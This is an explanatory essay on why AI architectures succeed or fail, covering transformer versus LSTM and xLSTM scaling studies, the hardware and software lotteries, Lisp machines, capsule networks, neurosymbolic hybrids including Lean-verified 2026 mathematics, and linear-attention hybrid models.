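The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb. Their 2023 figure extrapolates to roughly 65,000 times that much compute. They calculated that if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger than measured, with the curves still matching at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the study, whose figures Forethought reports, put the transformer's gain in 2017 at 91-fold instead of 77-fold.

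The choice of LSTM matters too. Gundlach and colleagues had some grounds for using a plain one-layer LSTM, since a two-layer version did worse at every size they tested and had a lower exponent. But LSTM developers had years to find good settings for small benchmarks and almost no time to find them for large ones, while whole laboratories have worked out how to scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. This is a serious possibility, because Melis and colleagues moved the LSTM from last place to first by tuning alone.

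Two other choices probably affected the comparison in opposite directions. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, too short for attention to benefit much from its advantage over long distances. The LSTM's training signal stopped after 32 tokens, which limited what it could learn even within those texts.

Other evidence on exponents is mixed. Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, but Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures. It is fairly safe to say that the transformer's advantage over the standard LSTM grew with compute over the small range tested, but the claim that it reached several hundredfold by 2023 is much weaker.

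### A recurrent network that keeps up

Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, kept working on the design, and his group in Linz developed the xLSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with transformers at far larger sizes than Gundlach and colleagues had used. They analysed 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

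The version they tested can be trained in parallel because its gates depend on the current input and no longer on the previous output. Suppose the first step turns a stored number c into 0.9c + 2, and the second halves the result and adds 1. Together they give 0.45c + 2, a formula a computer can work out without the value of c. It can merge many steps in this way. In training, Beck and colleagues' program processed 64 tokens at a time in parallel, so a text of 8,192 tokens needed 128 sequential steps instead of 8,192. When the model writes text, it works step by step, with a memory of fixed size.

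That memory is also much larger. An LSTM with 256 cells carries 512 numbers from one step to the next, while a single xLSTM memory unit that stores and looks up information using 256-number vectors carries about 65,800.

At every level of compute tested, the best xLSTMs had lower error than the best transformers. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent operation, which needs less compute than attention on long texts and so allows a larger model for the same total compute. The advantage was greater with texts of 16,384 tokens than with 2,048. An xLSTM also took 30 to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size to produce its first token after a prompt of about 16,000 tokens.

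With 22 training tokens per weight, Beck and colleagues measured similar exponents, 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM. They fitted both without a floor for the error, so the exponents can be compared with each other but not with those of Gundlach and colleagues. If the difference is real, the xLSTM's advantage in compute shrinks by about 13% with each tenfold increase in compute, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

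This makes it hard to blame recurrence itself for the LSTM's poor scaling. Besides its new gates and larger memory, the xLSTM alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does. The LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment had a single recurrent layer without this alternating stack, so their comparison measured the whole transformer design, not just attention. Beck and colleagues did not test which of the changes closed the gap, but they cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which other designs whose computation grows in proportion to sequence length scaled about as well as transformers.

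One reason for caution is that several of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, so they had more reason to perfect their own model than its rival, although they trained both with the same recipe. They also did not compare it with mixture-of-experts or hybrid models. Finally, they measured only average error, and Jelassi and colleagues' phone-book test showed that a model can have a low average error and still be bad at looking things up, a weakness of any model with a fixed-size memory.

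## Hardware and software as a cause of success and failure

The experiments that compared the LSTM with the transformer counted operations, but developers also care how long training takes. Two programs that do the same number of operations on the same chip can differ a hundredfold in running time. An architecture can therefore fail because the hardware and software of its day run it slowly, even if it would do well against its rivals with the same number of operations.

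### Why equal numbers of operations take unequal time

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units, which can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory. Suppose a GPU can do 100 trillion operations a second, its memory can deliver 1 trillion bytes a second, and each number takes two bytes. The arithmetic units then stay busy only if the program does about 200 operations for every number it fetches.

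Suppose a layer has a 10,000 by 10,000 table of weights, which takes up 200 million bytes, and has to process 10,000 tokens, each represented by 10,000 numbers. This takes 2 trillion operations, regardless of the order in which they are done.

- If all the tokens are available, the program can multiply the weights by one large table of tokens. Moving the data takes 0.6 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 20, so the GPU is busy almost all the time.
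- If each token has to wait for the previous result, as in a recurrent network, the program fetches the whole weight table again for every token. Each fetch takes 0.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.002. The 10,000 tokens take 2 seconds, which is 100 times as long.

The example assumes that the weights don't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip. Processing 100 texts side by side would keep the GPU busy, because it would use each weight it fetched for 100 tokens, but each text would still take 2 seconds. Operations on single numbers use the GPU even less efficiently. Adding 1 to every number in a long list, for example, moves four bytes per operation, so the GPU reaches only 1/400 of its top speed.

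Real networks differ in the same way. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. According to the slides for *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, one of Google's LSTMs did 96 operations per byte of weights, and one of its convolutional networks did 2,888.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

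Her main example is the long wait for deep neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications (multiplying one table of numbers by another) that these networks require. GPUs were much better suited to them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

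Machine translation has a similar history. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a translation system from 2006 that used a neural language model, an idea that gained little support for almost a decade. As GPUs improved, researchers revived a neural design from 1997. Neural systems then took over the field's annual competitions within two years, and Google Translate switched to one in 2016.

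In both histories, hardware delayed a good idea. Under Hooker's definition, hardware can also let a worse idea win, which is much harder to show. She concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other machines. Hardware was also not the only cause of the delay, since neural networks lacked large labelled datasets.

She expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialised. Developing a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer designs that already have paying customers.

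### Lisp machines

Symbolic AI had computers built specially for it. Researchers wrote many of its programs in Lisp, a language that stores data in lists. Each item in a list comes with the memory address of the next. An item can be a number, a word or another list, so the computer constantly has to check each item's type. The PDP-10, a DEC computer on which many AI researchers ran Lisp, used 18-bit addresses, so a program could reach only 2^18, or 262,144, memory locations, too few for a large expert system.

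Engineers at MIT built a computer for Lisp in the 1970s, and several of them helped found Symbolics in 1980 to sell such machines. *Symbolics, Inc* (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues) explains that the hardware reserved four bits of every 32 to record the type of data in the rest. Instructions were also more compact. A short factorial program took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on an early Lisp machine. However, a Symbolics machine cost around $100,000, perhaps five times as much as a comparable DEC computer.

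Symbolics's income from products fell from $101.6 million in the 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988. Weinreb, a co-founder, explains the decline in *symbolics lisp machines*. Sun and other companies had begun selling workstations, powerful single-user computers built around mass-produced processors that became faster and cheaper every year. New software made Lisp on these machines "good enough for most purposes", and they could also run a growing range of other programs. Symbolics had to pay for its own chip development from sales in a tiny market, with only about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world by 1988.

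Graylin and colleagues put more blame on management. Symbolics had no agreed goal and designed nearly everything itself, including monitors. Weinreb accepts much of this criticism. Better managers might have moved the company into software sooner, but it is hard to see how they could have kept a specialised processor ahead of the mass market.

The end of Lisp machines doesn't explain the decline of expert systems, because cheaper computers could run the same programs. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military research programme that cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, tested the role of hardware more directly. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the programme, existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 of them a second. The planners wanted systems with 30,000 rules that ran 12,000 a second, at least 120 times as fast.

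The fast hardware arrived, but the expert systems did not scale, because the number of combinations they had to consider grew too quickly and people still could not write down enough knowledge. The programme did produce DART, a planning system that reportedly saved the military more during the first Gulf War than the whole programme had cost. But DART did one well-defined job, whereas the planners had hoped for a general expert system, and slow computers had not been the main obstacle to building one.

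### Capsule networks

Capsule networks had no special hardware and ran badly on GPUs. Their slowest operation was assigning parts to wholes, which *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, the 2017 paper by Hinton and two colleagues, calls routing by agreement. A capsule for a nose and a capsule for a mouth each predict the position and angle of a face. If their predictions agree, the face capsule becomes active. *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021) sets out the steps in detail.

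1. Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by learned tables of weights, one for each higher capsule, to predict that capsule's vector.
2. It divides its output among the higher capsules, equally at first.
3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions in proportion to these shares. It then "squashes" the total, which shrinks the vector's length to less than 1 and keeps its direction.
4. Each lower capsule compares its predictions with the results. Where they agree, it raises its score for that higher capsule and sends it a larger share in the next round.

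Steps 2 to 4 repeat, typically three times. A capsule's shares are proportional to e raised to the power of its scores. If there are two higher capsules and both score 0, each gets half. If one score rises to 1, that capsule's share rises to 73%.

The original network for recognising digits had 1,152 lower capsules with eight numbers each and ten higher capsules with 16 each. Step 1 therefore requires 11,520 separate multiplications, each by an 8-by-16 table of weights. One such table would fill only 128 of the 65,536 multipliers in Google's first TPU. The later steps are small operations that must run one after another.

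*CapsAcc* (2018) timed a trained capsule network on a GPU and found that the layer with the routing was about ten times slower than the earlier layers. Squashing took the most time.

Barham and Isard (2019), two Google researchers who ran into the same problem, blamed the software as well as the chips. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, they argue that programming tools for AI chips rely on a small set of heavily optimised routines called kernels (unrelated to the kernels of support vector machines). Common operations such as convolution have excellent kernels. For a new operation, the researcher can write a kernel by hand, which takes rare skill, or use a compiler to generate one automatically.

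According to Adrian Colyer's summary of Barham and Isard's paper, capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but not on GPUs or TPUs. Barham and Isard also tried compilers on an ordinary convolution, and after an hour's search one result was still eight times slower than the best available. One compiler did beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, but a whole network needs many kernels. The best option for capsules was to rewrite them using operations that the standard tools already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than necessary.

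Part of the problem was easy to fix. Two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang (2018), made training capsule networks 2.2 times faster by using a compiler to generate better kernels (*Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*).

The slowness may also have reduced accuracy. *Fast Inference in Capsule Networks Using Accumulated Routing Coefficients* (2019) suggests that capsule networks did poorly on harder images because deeper versions took too much computation to train. If that were the whole explanation, capsule networks should have worked well wherever researchers had enough computing power to train the deeper versions.

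*Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) re-examined the claim that capsule networks handle shifted, rotated or stretched digits better than convolutional networks. The original comparison had used a weak convolutional network. Adding one standard layer, which averages each feature over the whole image, made the convolutional network much better than the capsule network on this test. The capsule network's routing may even have reduced its robustness.

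In deeper capsule networks, capsules could also "die", meaning that they stopped becoming active. Mitterreiter and colleagues found that 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth layer had died in one network with five rounds of routing between layers. A faster chip would have run the network faster, but it would not have revived the capsules. Poor tools probably discouraged people from looking for a fix, so hardware may have contributed to the outcome, but the evidence for a design fault is stronger.

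### Attention and the GPU

Attention suited GPUs from the start because most of its work consists of large matrix multiplications. If a text has 1,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of 100 numbers, the network compares all pairs of tokens by multiplying a 1,000 × 100 matrix by a 100 × 1,000 matrix. This single operation performs 100 million multiplications without having to process the tokens one after another. A second large matrix multiplication then combines information from the positions the network has selected.

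Attention suited GPUs well but not perfectly. Between the two multiplications, the program must turn the scores into shares, and early versions wrote the full table of scores to memory. For 10,000 tokens, the table has 100 million entries and takes up 200 million bytes, and each layer produces several such tables. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released FlashAttention, a kernel that handles the scores in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, uses it as an example of software designed around how GPUs access memory.

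Some people conclude that the transformer simply won the hardware lottery. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), an essay by an independent researcher, argues that the economics of GPUs made the transformer the easiest choice and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol points out that developers use nearly the same design for text, images and sound, while the brain has differently structured regions. The use of one design for all three shows how widely the transformer has spread, but not that a better design was available.

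Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against the claim that the transformer beat the LSTM only because it suited GPUs better. The researchers compared the two by number of operations, so a GPU's idle time could not directly count against the LSTM, and the LSTM still needed many times as much compute as the transformer. The transformer also trained faster on GPUs. Because it had both advantages, their effects are hard to separate in the historical record.

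### The software lottery

Researchers also depend on shared software, which can narrow their choices even when the chip could run something else. Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery. They held 26 interviews of about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. About 69% of the participants worked in universities and 31% in industry.

Interviewees said that researchers used to write their own code for each project, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. They said shared tools such as PyTorch and Hugging Face cut the time a new student needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. But these tools also made unusual designs harder to pursue by comparison, and one participant said that people will do the "things that software makes easy".

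Citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, show how concentrated the field had become. In 2021, 46.7% of the archive's papers cited BERT and 27% cited the original transformer paper. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that anyone could download and adapt. Not every paper that cites BERT uses it, and researchers would also have widely adopted BERT if it were simply the best model available.

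The interviews can't show which explanation is right. Every participant had published at least three papers, and most worked at Western institutions. People who had given up on an unpopular design and left the field were unlikely to be included. The interviews are good evidence that software affects what researchers try, but not that it has kept a better architecture from succeeding.

The pressure has continued, since MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has also complained of immature tools for alternatives to full attention.

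### When tools follow ideas

Hooker notes that machine learning researchers came to treat hardware as something to work around rather than shape. But people also build hardware and software for ideas that look promising. Google designed the TPU because it already had many uses for neural networks. Yazdanbakhsh reports that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the alternatives. The LSTM also benefited from this investment, since the first TPU ran LSTMs among other networks.

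Linear attention is a more useful example because it has challenged the dominant design. Its simplest form updates a fixed-size state after every token, which leaves a GPU waiting for memory. Developers got round this by dividing the text into blocks, using large matrix multiplications within each block and passing the state only from one block to the next. Mamba's inventors wrote their own GPU code for its recurrent update, and other researchers have released an open library of fast kernels for many kinds of linear attention.

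The xLSTM's developers used the same block method, but only after changing the LSTM's gates to allow parallel training. An idea's supporters can therefore improve its odds in the lottery by altering it.

A small team can write a kernel in months, while a new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars. A design that existing chips could run well with better code therefore has much better prospects than one that needs a new kind of chip. Saphra and colleagues recommend that researchers write algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, partly to create demand for it. That may work for features that chipmakers already plan to add, such as support for skipping zeros, but it is a weak reason to expect a chip for an architecture that nobody uses yet.

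### Separating speed from merit

Training time depends on two quantities that a forecaster can look up or measure separately:

time = operations needed ÷ (the chip's top speed × the share of that speed the program reaches)

Suppose a transformer reaches 50% of a GPU's top speed. A new design needs half as many operations for the same error but reaches only 10%, so training takes 2.5 times as long. If better kernels raise its share to 40%, training takes 37.5% less time than for the transformer. A second design also reaches 10% but needs twice as many operations as the transformer. Even if perfect kernels raised its share to 50%, training would still take twice as long as for the transformer. So although both designs look slow today, only the first is a good candidate for a comeback.

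The cases so far fall into different groups when speed and merit are separate.

| Design | Speed on the machines of its time | Results apart from speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks before GPUs | Slow | Improved with more data and compute | Took over when GPUs and large datasets arrived |
| Expert systems | Fast enough, on special and then ordinary computers | Did not scale to broad tasks | Overtaken |
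| Capsule networks | Slow, partly because of missing kernels | Poor on large images, with dead capsules in deeper layers | Dead end so far |
| Standard LSTM | Slow to train | Needed more compute in small tests | Overtaken |
| xLSTM | Fast after changes to the design and custom code | Slightly lower average error than the transformer | Still in development |

The two measurements are not fully independent. With enough compute for 100 training runs of a transformer, a laboratory can do only ten runs of a design that takes ten times as long, so it will probably find worse settings for the slow design. A small deficit at equal compute may disappear with more tuning, as the LSTM's did in tests by Melis and colleagues. A forecaster should put more weight on a large deficit that persists across sizes, or on a fault, such as dead capsules, that faster code has not fixed.

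## Symbolic hybrids: designs that failed and parts that survived

A symbolic hybrid, now usually called a neurosymbolic system, joins a learned network to explicit rules, logic or a program. Networks can learn from messy examples to recognize what a picture shows, which logic programs can't, but they make mistakes in long chains of reasoning that a logic program would carry out exactly. Since the 1990s researchers have joined the two in at least four ways, and the outcome depended largely on where they connected them.

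### Rules as starting weights

In the early 1990s a group at the University of Wisconsin set a neural network's starting weights from written rules instead of at random. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes the method, KBANN, which combines expert knowledge with labelled examples. It turns each rule into a unit of the network.

Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, used KBANN to find splice junctions, which mark the ends of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it reads a gene. Biologists had rules for recognising them that were only roughly correct. In a simplified version, a position is a junction if the next two letters are G and T and there is no stop signal nearby. The matching unit could have these weights:

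- 4 if the first letter is G
- 4 if the second letter is T
- −4 if there is a stop signal nearby

With a threshold of 6, the unit switches on for G and T together, which give 8. It stays off for G alone, or for G and T with a stop signal, each of which gives 4. Before training, the unit behaves exactly like the rule. It also has connections to the neighbouring letters, with weights near zero. Some real junctions lack the T. If training raises the weights of three typical neighbours to 1 each, then G and those neighbours give 7, and the unit accepts a junction that the rule would reject. The real units used a smooth version of the threshold so that backpropagation could adjust their weights.

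The group's best-known test used 106 short pieces of bacterial DNA, half of which contained a promoter, the place where a cell starts to read a gene. The written rules were so strict that they rejected all 106. A network that started from those rules made 4 mistakes, while one that started from random weights made 8. The difference could be luck, but starting from the rules at least did not make the network less accurate.

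KBANN needed a subject with fairly good existing rules and few labelled examples. The starting weights, which came from those rules, matter less as examples accumulate, because training has more chances to correct a bad start. Training also changes the weights until a unit no longer matches any rule a biologist could read. KBANN looks like a dead end, but developers still like to start from useful weights, which they now get from earlier training on large datasets.

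### A network that sees and a program that reasons

Other hybrids keep the neural network and the symbolic program separate. Jiayuan Mao built one that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. The network lists the objects with their colours, materials and positions. The program then finds the rubber and green objects in the list and compares their positions.

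According to Mao's figures in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and the hybrid needed a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid still reached 92%. It probably needs fewer examples because its network has less to learn. Eight colours, three shapes and two materials make 48 kinds of object and 2,304 ordered pairs of kinds, but only 13 properties to recognise. The program already contains the meaning of "behind", so the network doesn't have to learn it from pairs.

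The weak point is the list that the network passes to the program. Suppose the network is 55% sure that an object is a cube and 45% sure that it is a cylinder. The program receives only the word "cube", so if the object is a cylinder, the answer may be wrong. Backpropagation can't correct the mistake from the final answer alone, because lowering 55% to 54% still produces "cube" and the same answer. The perceptron's threshold units caused the same difficulty. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of objects. If a question involves four objects and the network identifies each correctly 97% of the time, it gets all four right only 89% of the time.

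A translation into logic can go wrong in the same way. In 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, worked with Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, to test whether GPT-3 could translate an English question into Cyc's logical language. According to Scientific American, the output amazed Cyc's staff at first, but it contained errors, including one in which a date was touching a blue object. A logic engine would have reasoned correctly from that statement and still given a useless answer.

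Researchers partly solved this problem by replacing true and false with degrees of truth. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each statement a number between 0 and 1. If "this is rubber" has the value 0.9 and "this is behind the green cube" has 0.8, a program can multiply them and give the combined statement 0.72. A small change in either number now changes the result, so the program can use errors in the result to correct the network. But it has to keep track of many possibilities. A rule about three objects has 1,000 combinations to check in a scene with ten objects, and a million in a scene with 100.

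The remedy also leaves the vocabulary fixed. If nobody included "cracked" among the properties, the system can't answer a question about cracks. Mao hopes that future systems will invent their own symbols.

A recent robotics experiment shows both the appeal and the narrowness of the approach. Timothy Duggan and three colleagues at Tufts University tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack piece by piece without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts with three blocks. The better of two purely learned models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, succeeded in 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the learned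 models always failed.

Longer solutions explain only part of the drop. Three blocks take at least seven moves and four take at least 15. If every move were equally likely to fail, the learned model's success rate would fall from 34% to about 10% and the hybrid's from 95% to about 90%. Both did worse than that, so the fourth block added difficulty beyond the extra moves, though much less for the hybrid. Marcus concedes that the Tufts system was purpose-built. Someone had to give it a planner suited to the puzzle, and a different household task might need a different planner.

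### A memory that a network learns to use

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes an attempt at Google DeepMind to have a network learn the program itself, without hand-written rules. The researchers connected the network to a separate memory, much as a computer's processor is connected to its memory chips. The machine is a hybrid only in a loose sense, because it was meant to learn the kind of procedure that programmers write.

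The network looks something up by producing a list of numbers called a key. The machine compares the key with every row of the memory and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. Suppose three rows hold the numbers 5, 2 and 9, and their shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The machine reads the weighted average, which is 5.05. If it then writes a 7 with the same shares, each row moves a fraction of the way to 7 equal to its share, giving 6.80, 2.25 and 8.90.

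An ordinary computer would have read exactly 5, written exactly 7 and left the other rows alone. The blur is deliberate because it lets backpropagation work out how each share should change, but it also damages the memory. A row that receives a share of 0.05 in each of ten writes meant for other rows keeps only 60% of its original content. The network therefore has to learn shares very close to 0 or 1, but shares that extreme barely respond to small changes, so training has little gradient to learn from.

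Graves and colleagues reported that the machine could learn copying, sorting and looking up an associated item from examples alone, and called these results preliminary. *A review on Neural Turing Machine* (2019) notes that the team tested five tasks, each of which a simple program could do. Later groups tried to fix the machine's weaknesses. *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* (2016) lists one group that changed the design so that training converged better, and another that used trial and error with rewards to avoid using the entire memory in every lookup. The same paper describes the neural GPU, a network that learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 digits and could then multiply numbers of 2,000 digits, which is impressive for a network but something every computer can already do.

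The Neural Turing Machine did not become a general way to learn programs, but its lookup step is a form of attention, which became the core of the transformer. Another group published attention for translation in the same year, so the Neural Turing Machine should not get all the credit.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, proves statements in geometry. Its symbolic half is a deduction engine that applies hand-written rules to the known facts until nothing new follows, much as XCON's engine did. Its learned half is a language model that suggests points to add to the diagram, which the engine can't do.

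Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. The engine works through the given facts, doesn't reach the goal and stops.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has AB = AC and BD = CD, and both smaller triangles share the side AD. The two triangles match in all three sides, so their angles match too, and the proof is complete.

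In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model makes suggestions and a symbolic engine makes all the deductions, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. This is the main advantage over a program that has to use a network's output unchecked. DeepMind also used the engine to generate about 100 million artificial examples to train the language model. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with ten for the best earlier program.

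AlphaProof, from July 2024, uses Lean in place of a geometry engine. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, with a small core program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. AlphaProof's network suggests a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what is left to prove. The network then trains on the proofs that succeed. After people translated the problems into Lean, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

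By 2026 models could do much of the translation too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on AI and mathematics, reported in November that this ability to "autoformalize" proofs is changing mathematics. GPT-3's failure with Cyc was evidence about an early model, and treating it as a permanent limit would have been a mistake.

### The Lean proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) comes with a written proof and a Lean version. Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that the agents ran for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. This suggests that Lean mainly checked a finished argument, although the agents may also have used it along the way.

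OpenAI released 372 more results in October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses several, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even roughly optimal solutions to many problems. That proof has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the conjecture, found the written version impossible to read without AI help. Lean could therefore confirm the proof before any person understood it.

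*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, or about 156. The other 216 or so are at least partly ordinary written mathematics, so the model did not need a full Lean version to produce a result. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean versions as it obtains them, which is also consistent with formal checking often coming last. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt.

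*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results from November that relied heavily on AI. Two of them, about fluids with no outside force acting on them, have both a written proof and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns a viscous fluid, first builds an approximate solution numerically, then shows rigorously that an exact one lies close to it. The third result, Levent Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, exists only in Lean. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its length as 17.4 million lines, which Alpöge produced with Anthropic's models. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

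In all these proofs the clearly symbolic part is Lean, a separate, human-written program that can run without a language model. AlphaProof was built around Lean and can't work without it. The 2026 models can write proofs in ordinary prose, so for them Lean is better described as a tool. But if Lean graded millions of practice proofs during training, it helped set the models' weights, even if the finished models never call it. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed whether its model wrote each proof in one go and then had Lean verify it, or went back and forth with Lean. He also raised the possibility that the results came from a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no benefit outside mathematics.

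Lean also avoids the constant rule changes that made expert systems such as XCON hard to maintain, because its core rules of logic hardly change. But few subjects have such a checker. Programs can test software and verify proofs, but no comparable program can confirm a medical diagnosis.

### Who gets to claim the result

Marcus counts these systems as a win for neurosymbolic AI. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* extended the claim to language models that use tools. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* then made the same case for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code's leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which Marcus compares to classical symbolic AI. He also argues that symbolic AI does an important part of the work whenever a model runs code.

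An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called the 2025 essay a surrender. If giving a model access to Python counts as a win for Marcus's side, the commenter wrote, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. On this view, a general learned model decides when to write code, what to write and what to do with the answer, and Python is just a tool it uses, like a calculator.

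The charge that Marcus has surrendered is unfair in one respect, because he had already written in 2018 that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue specifically against the idea that larger models are all the field needs, and the value of code execution and proof checkers supports them on that point.

The evidence from Claude Code is much weaker. Almost all software contains if-then branches, including the software around every chatbot, so a definition of "neurosymbolic" that counts them excludes almost nothing. Marcus also says Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling, but he reports no test of this. A test would need to run the same software with an older model, and the newest model with much simpler software, to see which change hurt performance more.

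The tool argument can also be stretched too far. AlphaGeometry can't prove anything without its deduction engine, so calling the engine a tool understates its role. Richard Sutton, known for arguing that general methods with more computing power beat hand-built knowledge, told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". That fits KBANN's record better than AlphaGeometry's, since AlphaGeometry's hand-written rules did most of the proving.

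### One forecast with three answers

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 70% chance that the leading AI systems would be neurosymbolic hybrids by the end of 2026. How the forecast resolves depends on the definition of "neurosymbolic hybrid".

| System | Explicit rules or logic inside the network | Cannot do its job without a symbolic program | Uses any symbolic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | No | Yes | Yes |
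| AlphaProof | No | Yes | Yes |
| General model that can run Python | None known | No | Yes |
| Claude Code | None known | Disputed | Yes |

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the leading systems are general models with tools, so the forecast came true on the broadest reading and failed on the narrowest. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 on the broad reading and 0.49 on the narrow one. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 on either.

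The broad reading is also irrelevant to whether something will replace the transformer. AlphaGeometry's language model is a transformer, and a model that calls Python or Lean keeps the same network. To forecast a successor, forecasters would have to ask what is inside the network. To judge the value of symbolic programs, they could instead name a task and ask how far a system's score falls when its developers remove the program.

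## Recurrence inside the transformer: the hybrid models of 2025 and 2026

Recurrent layers have returned in some of the largest language models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Of its 93 layers, 69 carry a fixed-size state from token to token, as an LSTM does, and the other 24 apply attention to the whole text. MiniMax, another Chinese company, had released a model of this kind in January 2025 and dropped the design nine months later. The two companies published enough about their choices to show where they disagreed.

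### From a growing store to a fixed table

In an attention layer, each token leaves behind two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like a label and the value holds the information. A new token produces a third list, the query, and the layer compares it with every earlier key. Apart from a constant that scales the comparison, the formula is

output = Σ exp(q·kᵢ) vᵢ ÷ Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

where q·kᵢ multiplies the matching numbers of the query and key i and adds up the results, and Σ adds over all the tokens so far. The exponential gives a key that matches well a much larger share than one that matches slightly. The model has to keep every key and value, because any later query might need them. Engineers call this store the KV cache.

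Linear attention drops the exponential and, in its simplest form, the division. The output is then Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ. The query now only multiplies each term, so it can move outside the sum:

output = q × (Σ kᵢ × vᵢ)

Here kᵢ × vᵢ is a table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value. The layer can add each new table to a running total, S, and throw the key and value away. S stays the same size however long the text becomes.

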